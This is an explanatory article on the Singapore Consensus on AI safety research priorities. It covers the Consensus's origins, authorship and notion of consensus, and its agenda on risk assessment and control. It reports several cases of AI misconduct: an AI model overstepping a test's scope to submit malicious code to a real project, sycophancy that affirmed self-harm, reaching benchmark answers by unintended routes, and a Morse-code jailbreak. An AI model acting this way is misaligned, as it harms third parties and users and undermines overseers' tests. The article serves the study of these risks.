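# The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities

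## What the Consensus is and what came before it, 2023 to early 2025

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (the Consensus) is a research agenda that surveys the open technical problems scientists would have to work on to make artificial intelligence trustworthy, reliable and secure. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft. The Consensus was published on 8 May, according to a notice from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out in July 2026.

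*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) runs to a little over 30 pages and has three parts. Risk assessment covers how to find out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Development covers how to build systems that behave as intended. Control covers how to monitor a system after its release and step in when something goes wrong. Each part consists of short entries on particular lines of research. In the few sentences it gives to off-switches, for example, *The Singapore Consensus* notes that a system is hard to shut down when it is spread over many machines, or when it is doing a job, such as driving, that something else has to take over. It lists building reliable switches into real systems as the main problem to work on.

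The Singapore Consensus covers technical research and leaves out research on AI policy, so it offers no view on, for example, whether a government should have the power to block the release of a model. It focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. This category includes chatbots and models that handle images, sound or the movements of a robot. It also includes AI agents, which plan and act over several steps with little or no human oversight, but not programs that only play chess. The Consensus states that technical work on general-purpose AI is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

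### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from systems engineering. The Consensus states in its glossary that other authors use the same words differently and that its definitions apply only within the document.

An AI model is a computer program, often one that a developer has trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use. The difference decides where a safeguard belongs. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. If "the system" means the language model alone, the filter stands outside it, and research on the filter counts as control. If "the system" means the whole product, the filter is one of its parts, and the same research counts as development. (The example comes from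 the caption to a diagram in the Consensus. The two area numbers that the caption gives for the filter are each one too low, apparently a slip, since the rest of the caption follows the document's own numbering.)

Four more terms describe how engineers decide what a system should do and check that it does. A hypothetical chatbot that answers questions for a pharmacy helps to distinguish them.

- **Specification** is a precise definition of the behaviour wanted. For the chatbot, one line of it might be: never suggest more than the maximum dose on the packet.
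- **Verification** means giving evidence or proof that the system meets its specification. The glossary sums it up as "did I build the system right?" Here it would mean showing, by testing or by proof, that the chatbot never goes over the maximum.
- **Validation** means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society: "did I build the right system?" The chatbot could keep to its rule without exception and still fail, because the dose on the packet is too high for someone with kidney disease.
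- **Assurance** is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. It takes in specification, validation, design, implementation and verification.

Alignment is harder to define. The glossary describes it as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, but scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values today's models have, if they have any. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that, in practice, much research uses a narrower meaning, which is making AI behave as intended.

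In the Consensus, "control" means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. This is the engineering sense of the word, as in a thermostat controlling a room's temperature. AI safety researchers often use "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to get around them. The Consensus includes that work as one of many control methods, alongside user monitoring and off-switches.

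### Defence in depth

The three areas fit together through defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The Consensus shares this idea with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, the government-backed review of evidence on which it builds. The report uses infectious disease as an example. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through, but together they cut the risk substantially. For AI, safeguards can also apply outside the model, including controls on training data, such as certain DNA sequences, and on the equipment and reagents that an attacker would need.

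How much the extra layers are worth depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule for independent layers, which is to multiply their miss rates. It also complains that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection a layer adds. The multiplication fails when safeguards share a weakness. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and any attack that beats one also beats the others, the chance of getting through all three can be as high as 10%, and two of the safeguards have added nothing.

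Real cases will mostly lie somewhere between. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a trick that works against all three safeguards, that the failures are otherwise independent, and that each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall. Then a little over 2% of attacks succeed, about twenty times the rate if all failures were independent, and nearly all of them use the shared trick. One candidate for such a trick is writing in a language that was rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which safety training could fail when a user did this, and a filter that learned from similar data may well have the same gap.

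Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is ten times as often as the single technique. Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing, including a sudden jump in AI capability and developers' unwillingness to bear the cost of safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation. For research funding, they drew the lesson that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than one that fails less often.

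This analysis was theoretical and did not measure failure rates. It covered techniques that work through training and design, and left out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai regard as promising further layers. It therefore counts mainly against combining safeguards within the development area, and much less against combining development with assessment and control, though I would not rely too heavily on that distinction.

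 A company that will not pay for safer training may not pay for monitoring either.

The Consensus contains no estimate of how independent its layers are, though it lists a related research task, to combine several control strategies and try to quantify their joint chance of success. Bengio and colleagues write that defence in depth suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but is generally not enough for complex systemic risks, which they say include disruption of the labour market.

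### The 2023 conference

The Singapore government and the Topos Institute held the first Singapore Conference on AI from 4 to 6 December 2023. Its subject was much wider than that of the April 2025 meeting. The official press release, MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), reports 42 delegates and lists the 12 questions they produced. According to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), the delegates, who included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI, began with 170 questions, narrowed them down through discussion and indicative votes, and wrote a 74-page report in three days. For each question, they set out the assumptions behind it, its exact meaning and importance, and some signs of progress. The organisers wanted agreement on which issues were important before anyone proposed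 solutions.

Four of the 12 questions concern safety fairly directly: how to make AI models and systems reliable and trustworthy, how to elicit and implement the values and norms that AI should follow, how to mitigate catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, and how to establish methods for evaluating safety. The question on catastrophic risks includes an acknowledgement that opinions differ on how severe, probable and urgent the risks are, which let people who disagreed about the risks agree on the question. The other eight cover topics including data sharing, regulation, education, fair competition and disinformation.

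The 12 questions overlap only partly with the Consensus. Their themes of reliability, values and evaluation return in 2025 as development, specification and risk assessment, but none of the questions is specifically about overseeing systems after release. The delegates also did not set priorities among them. Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) notes that the order is only for ease of reference, and that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of individual participants. The method carried over most clearly. Singapore invites researchers from rival companies and countries, and they publish a joint text about what needs answering.

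### The 2024 framework

The closest forerunner in content is one page of a government guide. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital economy, wrote the guide with the AI Verify Foundation, a body Singapore set up to develop AI testing tools. A draft appeared on 16 January 2024 and the final version on 30 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Generative AI Development*, an entry in a policy tracker. The guide is voluntary. Businesses can adapt it for their own use, according to Privacy World's *Singapore Publishes Generative AI Model Governance Framework* (2024).

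AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine "dimensions", including accountability, data, incident reporting, security and content provenance. The eighth, safety and alignment research and development, opens with the shortcomings of existing methods. The main way of giving models acceptable values was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its further training, but the framework notes that this has limitations. Large models also lacked interpretability, meaning that nobody could properly explain their inner workings, and their results were not always reproducible. The framework warns that people's ability to align and control AI could fall behind the risks, both present ones such as bias and future catastrophic ones.

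The framework divides the research in two, using terms from a 2023 survey of the field. "Forward alignment" means developing models that are better aligned to begin with. The example is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI does the judging according to parameters that humans have defined. According to the framework, this makes feedback cheaper to collect and may help people oversee more advanced systems, but it has drawbacks of its own. "Backward alignment" means evaluating a model after its training. The examples are tests for dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly, such as self-replication or long-term planning, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings to find the source of bad behaviour.

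Companies were doing most alignment research, so the page's writers welcomed the new safety institutes, or their equivalents, in the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. Because talent and resources were limited, they called for global cooperation to map the research directions systematically, then use the map to choose jointly the areas with the most impact. A footnote mentions an initial S$50 million for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which began work in June 2022 on trustworthy AI and other technologies.

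### The International AI Safety Report

The map needed an internationally accepted account of the evidence, which a separate process was already producing. At the Bletchley Park summit in the UK in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the institute that Bengio founded, cites the UN climate panel's reports as the inspiration. According to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the British government's page on the project, an interim version came out in May 2024. The full report followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit in February.

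The *International AI Safety Report* is the work of 96 experts. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the techniques for addressing them, and it recommends no policies. The Consensus describes the report as "backed by 33 governments", but only 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The other three nominating bodies were the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

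The chapters on techniques were the useful part for someone drawing up a research agenda, because they recorded how few techniques worked reliably. Computer scientists could not guarantee that an AI system would never behave in a particular way. Further training, called fine-tuning, on only ten harmful texts could undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Many methods for managing AI risks were not yet validated, standardised or widely used.

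The Consensus closely follows the layout of these chapters. Its part on risk assessment refers to the report's section on identifying and assessing risk, its part on development to the section on training more trustworthy models, and its part on control to the section on monitoring and intervention. The report's section on technical methods for privacy has no counterpart in the Consensus. Some of the same people worked on both documents. Bengio sat on the planning committee for the Consensus, and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, helped coordinate its writing. The report's successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026.

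### What the Consensus took from the framework and what it added

The introduction to the Consensus draws heavily on the 2024 framework, including its wording. Both texts state that a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives "maximal space for innovation". Both also state that existing science does not fully cover all risks, and that research needs faster investment to keep up with commercially driven growth in capabilities. Two of the five writing coordinators worked at IMDA, so the resemblance is not surprising. The two texts differ after these shared points.

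| Point | 2024 framework (research dimension) | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One page | A little over 30 pages |
| Building safer AI | Forward alignment, with AI feedback as the example | Specification, training data, robustness, honesty, model editing, limits on capability, safety by design |
| Checking AI | Backward alignment: tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability | Split between risk assessment and verification |
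| After deployment | Not covered as research | One of the three areas |
| Reason to cooperate | Talent and resources are scarce | Rivals all lose from accidents and misuse |
| Money | Mentions S$50 million for an existing centre | None |
| Duties and deadlines | None | None |

The Consensus's biggest addition is detail: AI Verify Foundation had two broad categories and a few examples, while the Consensus has dozens of entries, most of which describe what current methods cannot yet do. The Consensus keeps the old division between building and evaluating but rearranges the contents. For instance, it moves interpretability from the evaluation of finished models into verification, which it treats as a stage of development.

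Research on systems after deployment is the clearest new subject. The framework did cover deployed systems in other dimensions, where it presented incident reporting by companies and the labelling of AI-generated content as good practice. The Consensus treats both as unsolved technical problems and adds others, such as how to verify the identity of an AI agent on the web, or how weaker systems could oversee stronger ones.

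Authorship also changed. The framework was a Singaporean government text, although Google, Meta, OpenAI and the US Department of Commerce were among those who sent comments. The Consensus names its contributors, who took part as individuals and whose employers included American AI companies and Chinese universities. That may be why it gives a different reason for working together. The framework argued that cooperation would save resources. The Consensus introduces "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety research or information that competitors can benefit from sharing without losing much competitive advantage. The model is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

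The Consensus is not binding. It assigns no tasks to companies or governments, commits no funds and sets no research deadlines. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials presented it as a practical, shared research agenda that governments and developers could draw on for their own strategies, which is a fair description of what it can do. Of the two steps the framework had called for, it completes the mapping but only begins choosing priorities. Despite the word "priorities" in the title, the entries are not ranked by urgency, so a funder who could support only a few would have to decide which ones without guidance from the Consensus.

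## April and May 2025: who met and how the text was written

The Consensus grew out of the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025. IMDA organised the meeting with support from its parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*.

The safety meeting took place during the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading conferences on machine learning, which Singapore hosted from 24 to 28 April. Singapore also held a national AI research week alongside ICLR, described in Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, opened the safety meeting. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on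 AI* (2025), she put attendance at ICLR at about 8,500, said she believed it was the first ICLR held in Asia, and said it therefore made sense to organise the research week too. The timing made it easier for Singapore's small government to bring together safety researchers from several continents.

The Consensus puts attendance at more than 100 people from 11 countries but does not name the countries. CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives slightly different figures. This notice from the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose fellow Dong Ting spoke on the risk assessment panel, lists nearly 100 people from over a dozen countries and names nine of the countries, including Germany and Italy. No contributor on the published list has a German or Italian employer, so the notice may be based on nationality or include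 attendees who are not on the list.

The schedule in Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), as it stood two days before the event, began with Yoshua Bengio speaking on the *International AI Safety Report* and future research. It then set aside 90 minutes for development, an hour for breakout groups, 90 minutes for risk assessment and an hour for control. The four hours on development, risk assessment and control would have given each of 100 people less than two and a half minutes if divided equally, so detailed comments on a text of about 30 pages would have had to come mostly in writing.

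### Why Singapore wanted a consensus

Teo gave several reasons for the meeting. Singapore does not make the most advanced chips or models, but it could still contribute to governing AI. It already held high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but the science of AI safety was less developed than the science behind those sectors. Safety research often failed to reach the policy discussions where it was needed. Teo asked the participants to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research" and hoped the results would inform a meeting of digital ministers a month later.

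Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan the meeting and write the text, gave a more diplomatic reason. The US and the UK had refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris AI summit in February, and Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The next summit, in India, was not due until 2026, and Singapore chose not to wait for it.

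These two purposes conflict. A roadmap is more useful if it leaves out less promising research, but people agree more easily on a list that includes everyone's favourite. The finished text lists dozens of entries without ranking them, so it serves Tegmark's purpose better than Teo's.

### From consultation draft to publication

The drafting began with an expert planning committee of eight academics. Three worked in the US (Tegmark at MIT, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell at Berkeley), two in China (Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua), two in Canada (Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at the Mila institute) and one in Singapore (Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University).

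The committee prepared a consultation draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other documents, which Singapore AISI lists. Three of the 13 came from AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and two from government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). The other eight were research papers, surveys and a database of AI risks, including the 2023 survey from which the 2024 framework took "forward" and "backward" alignment. The Google DeepMind paper dates from April 2025, the month of the meeting, so the committee was still adding sources late in the drafting.

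Six of the eight committee members had co-written one of the 13 source documents, a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, so the committee was partly summarising its own work. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the other sources vary a good deal. Still, the participants started from a text by people who had already agreed on much of it.

All participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. The five writing coordinators were Tegmark and Stephen Casper of MIT, Sören Mindermann of Mila, and Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA. None of the five worked for a Chinese institution or an AI company, although people from both could comment. The finished report appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting, and a version followed on the preprint server arXiv in late June.

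The organisers did not publish the consultation draft or the comments with the report, so outsiders cannot see what the participants changed. A few details in the final text suggest that someone rearranged it. The clearest is the caption about the bioweapons filter, which gives two area numbers, each one too low. Those numbers would be correct if development came first, control second and risk assessment last.

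CISS also lists the meeting's sessions in that order, although the official programme put risk assessment before control. Perhaps Dong, who took part in discussing the draft, remembered the order of the draft rather than that of the sessions. The part on risk assessment contains a second leftover. A passage on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, refers readers to section 1.6 for the interaction between a system and the outside world, but section 1.6 covers dangerous capabilities and the relevant discussion is in section 1.4.

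So the writers probably moved risk assessment to the front late in the drafting, which brought the Consensus into line with the *International AI Safety Report*. They corrected most of the numbers but missed a few. This doesn't show whether they also changed the substance.

### Who is on the list

The report names 106 individual contributors and the eight committee members, a total of 113 people because Tegmark is in both groups. The table sorts them by employer, using the first one listed for anyone with two. Some boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, Concordia AI is an advisory organisation rather than a research institute.

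| Type of employer | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large American AI companies | 11 | Google DeepMind (4), OpenAI (2), Microsoft (2), Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
| Institutions in mainland China | 15 | Tsinghua University (8), Chinese Academy of Sciences (2), Shanghai AI Laboratory (2), Concordia AI (2), Beijing Academy of AI |
| Government AI safety institutes | 9 | UK (3), Japan (2), South Korea (2), France, Singapore |
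| Other public bodies | 12 | IMDA (4), MDDI (2), EU AI Office, OECD |
| Universities and research institutes outside mainland China | 34 | MIT (6), Mila (4), National University of Singapore (3) |
| Non-profit and industry groups | 24 | METR (2), Transluce (2), Redwood Research, RAND, Frontier Model Forum |
| Other companies | 8 | Scale AI, Faculty AI, Resaro |

Roughly 40 of the 113 people named have employers based in the US, about 20 in Singapore, 15 in China, about a dozen in the UK and eight in Canada.

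Many contributors came from China, but more than half of those were from Tsinghua, which also supplied both Chinese committee members. Six competing American developers had at least one employee on the list, which is unusual for a document that discusses how AI might escape human control. Those developers' eleven employees made up only about a tenth of the total. Most contributors study, test or regulate AI, and would not decide whether a company funds the research.

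Several of the non-profits work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI, Redwood Research and Palisade Research. Fewer work mainly on present harms. One that does is Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for problems such as bias and had already run a testing exercise with the Singapore government. This balance matters because the Singapore Consensus claims to represent a field in which researchers disagree about how much attention each kind of harm deserves.

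### Who is missing

No US federal agency appears on the list of contributors. The only American public body on it is New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation. NIST housed the federal AI safety institute, and its guidelines on misuse were among the 13 source documents, but none of its staff are listed. The US and the UK had both declined to sign the Paris declaration, yet three people from the UK's institute contributed, so the dispute over it cannot by itself explain why US federal agencies are absent.

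The list includes no Chinese ministry or regulator. It also includes none of China's large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, and it does not include DeepSeek. It does include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, which both train models. Teo had told the meeting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were catching up with closed ones, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were a large part of the reason. The Consensus calls for research on making such models harder to tamper with, and those two companies are among the best placed to use the results.

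This gap also weakens the idea of areas of mutual interest. The idea is modeled on cooperation between Boeing and Airbus, which are direct rivals. In Singapore, American companies mostly met Chinese academics. Academics may relay arguments to companies and ministries at home, and some advise them, but they have no commercial secrets to weigh against the benefits of sharing.

Other regions are also poorly represented. No contributor works for an institution in India or Africa, and the only visible link to Latin America is the Chilean branch of Inria, a French research institute. Two IMDA officials later wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that research should take Southeast Asia's needs into account. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country with an employer on the list.

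The list of contributors is an imperfect record of who attended. A page of participants from Singapore Conference on AI (2025) includes Joey Zhou of Singapore's research agency A*STAR, who is not among the final contributors, so someone from an organisation missing from the list could also have attended without being named. Conversely, some contributors may not have attended. Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025) labels Hempleman a "contributor", while most of the other profiles use "participant". Hempleman worked in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, which is another tie between the two documents.

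The names also changed between versions. The preprint of the Singapore Consensus has 88 author entries, but Lee and Wilfred each appear twice, so it credits 86 people, 27 fewer than the May report. The contributors from Anthropic and Meta are gone, as are both from Japan's safety institute and the one from the OECD. Neither version explains the change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI remain, and several university researchers are also missing, so the removals are weak evidence that companies were backing away. The duplicate entries suggest that the list was assembled hastily. Preprints often require each author's explicit permission, and some of the 27 may not have replied.

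### What "consensus" means here

The organisers and their colleagues have described the agreement in increasingly strong terms. In its account of the process, the report describes the text as "designed to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The organisers' web page, under the name of Singapore AISI, gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" around important research domains. The two officials in *Strengthening global AI Safety* wrote that the text reflects the shared priorities of over 100 experts. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) presented it as a "shared global understanding" of the highest-priority problems. The same page misdates the 2025 meeting to May.

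The contributors took part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers, so listing a contributor from OpenAI does not commit the company to anything. The report mentions no vote, ranking exercise or minimum level of support for including a topic. Its writers tried to include the topics and terms that researchers from academia, industry and civil society suggested.

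A process of this kind adds topics more readily than it removes them, and a long list can then look more unanimous than it is. Suppose 100 people consider 40 topics, and each person thinks 10 of them are important. If the writers keep every topic that somebody wants and nobody strongly opposes, all 40 can survive. The average topic then has

100 × 10 / 40 = 25 supporters,

or a quarter of the room. Everyone could honestly accept the document, since it contains their 10 topics and does no harm by including the other 30. It would be wrong to conclude that 100 experts share 40 priorities.

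The organisers could have measured agreement by taking indicative votes, as delegates to the 2023 conference did, or by using the Delphi method, which the Consensus itself recommends for assessing risks that have not yet occurred. In a typical Delphi exercise, experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. If the organisers had done this with the research topics, they could have published the level of support for each one and shown where Chinese researchers differed from American ones, or company staff from academics. It would have taken longer than 12 days, and it might have exposed the disagreements that Tegmark hoped to play down.

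The writers handled definitions similarly. The glossary applies only within the document, so people could agree to the text without giving up their own vocabulary. But two contributors could also agree to a sentence about alignment and then work on different things.

The text records disagreement on the most divisive question, which is how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It repeats the finding of the *International AI Safety Report* that some experts think a loss of control within several years is implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The contributors could disagree about the size of the risk and still all want better ways to measure it, which is enough agreement for a research agenda.

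More than 100 people, including employees of six competing American developers and researchers at leading Chinese institutions, saw a draft, had the chance to object, and allowed their names to be listed with the final text. Two months after the Paris summit, this was some evidence that researchers were less divided than their governments. It is much weaker evidence about researchers who were not invited, and the Singapore Consensus does not explain how the organisers chose the guests.

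According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital Trust*, participants at the roundtable in Singapore about a month later "acknowledged" the text as an important document for future conversations. Governments did not adopt it. Singapore AISI calls it a living document and continues to invite comments.

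## The 2025 agenda on assessing risk

The Singapore Consensus describes risk assessment as estimating the likelihood and severity of a harm, comparing the result with a risk threshold, and acting if the result is too high. A risk threshold is a level, set in advance, that calls for a particular response, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release. Because risk can't be measured directly, developers often define thresholds using something they can measure, such as a model's score on a hacking test. The Consensus gives well-defined thresholds as its first example of an area of mutual interest.

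The Singapore Consensus divides research on risk assessment into seven topics: audits and benchmarks, forecasts of AI's effects on society, secure infrastructure for outside evaluators, the safety of the wider system around a model, metrology (the science of measurement), dangerous capabilities and propensities, and loss of control. The topics overlap a good deal because forecasts and thresholds can be no more reliable than the tests they are based on.

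Anthropic ran into the difficulty with thresholds in 2026. It had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model needed its next level of protection against automated AI research. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, the model roughly reached those scores, so they no longer settled the question. Anthropic still ruled the capability out, relying mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees. As a sensible precaution, it also wrote a sabotage risk report to the stricter standard, so that compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement.

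By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold itself (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, then examined the company's case. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is much less useful as a warning if well-informed people cannot tell whether models have crossed it.

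### What a test score can show

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help criminals break into company networks. They give it 50 puzzles that each require finding a hidden string of text in a simulated network, and it solves 30, or 60%. The Consensus distinguishes three kinds of validity that such a score might lack.

**Internal validity** concerns whether the score reflects the ability or some quirk of the test. If the solutions to 20 of the puzzles were online and the model had memorised them, it solved only 10 of the 30 that were new to it, or 33%. **External validity** concerns whether the result holds in the real world, where a company has staff who notice intruders and lock them out. **Construct validity** concerns whether the test measures the concept the evaluators care about. Here that is how much the model helps criminals, who also need to choose a victim, collect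 the money and avoid the police. A model could solve every puzzle and be little use for those other tasks. Construct validity is even harder to establish for abstract concepts such as deception or power-seeking, which evaluators cannot count the way they count solved puzzles.

Internal validity problems are often the easiest to fix. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its checks for cheating on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In the multi-agent version, the new checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

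External validity can't be fixed as quickly. The 2026 edition describes consistent gaps between AI agents' apparent abilities on benchmarks and the real tasks they perform reliably. Repeatability is also a problem. The Consensus cites research in which tests of AI systems' values gave very different results when simple details of the experiment changed.

Imprecise tests can also make developers act earlier than necessary, which may be why the Consensus treats metrology as a topic in its own right. If a developer must act before a model's true score on a test reaches 60, and the test can be wrong by 15 points either way, the developer has to act at a measured score of 45. It will then sometimes hold back a model whose true score is only 30. If the error were 3 points, it could wait until 57. Insurers have long experience quantifying risk, but the Consensus warns that their methods suit harms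 with a clear monetary cost and can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

Since 2025, tests have also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, and that the company kept its "low" rating but was less confident in it than before. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. Saturated tests are hard to replace because tasks that would occupy a skilled person for days take a lot of work to write and grade.

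### Capability, propensity and uplift

The Consensus distinguishes a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. A dangerous capability might be designing a cyberattack or giving expert help with a biological weapon. A propensity is how readily the system uses a capability, and in what circumstances. A model that can write malicious code but almost never does so unasked has the capability but little of the propensity. The distinction matters less for deliberate misuse, because the user supplies the intent.

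Tests of either kind can reveal a danger more easily than rule one out. The Consensus gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when a user asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after its release. The 2026 edition states more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Its example is GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that the model had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

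Evaluators can raise the lower bound by making the test conditions more favourable to the model. They can give it extra tools, adjust its internal workings, or test a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested helpful-only versions alongside ordinary ones from several points in training and used the highest score. This guards against mistaking a refusal for an inability, though evaluators still have to think of the right thing to try.

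Rare propensities are harder to find. If a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks, evaluators who run 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing:

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

A company whose model performs a million such tasks would then expect about 100 cases of sabotage. The Consensus therefore recommends developing efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities that do not show up in ordinary laboratory tests.

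In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a propensity it had not set out to measure while testing how well Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and these affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even for this one task. The result is also weak evidence of how often the model would overstep in ordinary office work.

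**Uplift studies** measure how much a model adds to what people could already do. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare how well both do the same task. The difference in performance is the uplift. This gets closer to measuring harm than quizzing the model on biology does, because a would-be attacker with a search engine can already find many of the answers.

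The 2026 edition cites one such study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which took place in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet. The participants attempted a workflow of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

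The result is mildly reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. But only four or five people in each group finished the workflow, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the outcome that matters most, and the pooled range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists. Its clearest lesson is about external validity. The 2026 edition cites a separate test on which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols, yet access to such models did not get novices through the laboratory work. A good trial also takes many months, and by the time this one appeared, several developers had stopped ruling out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their newer models.

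### Harms that have not happened yet

Policymakers who wait for such results face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the **evidence dilemma**. Acting early on an emerging risk may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it. Better forecasting can provide some of the evidence earlier, though it doesn't remove the dilemma.

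Some of that evidence comes from watching how people use AI now. The Consensus recommends studying usage data and running field tests that, like drug trials, begin with small, controlled trials and then expand. In an encouraging example from the 2026 edition, researchers analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the problem. But they did the analysis in hindsight, and many rises in what a forum discusses are not early signs of a problem.

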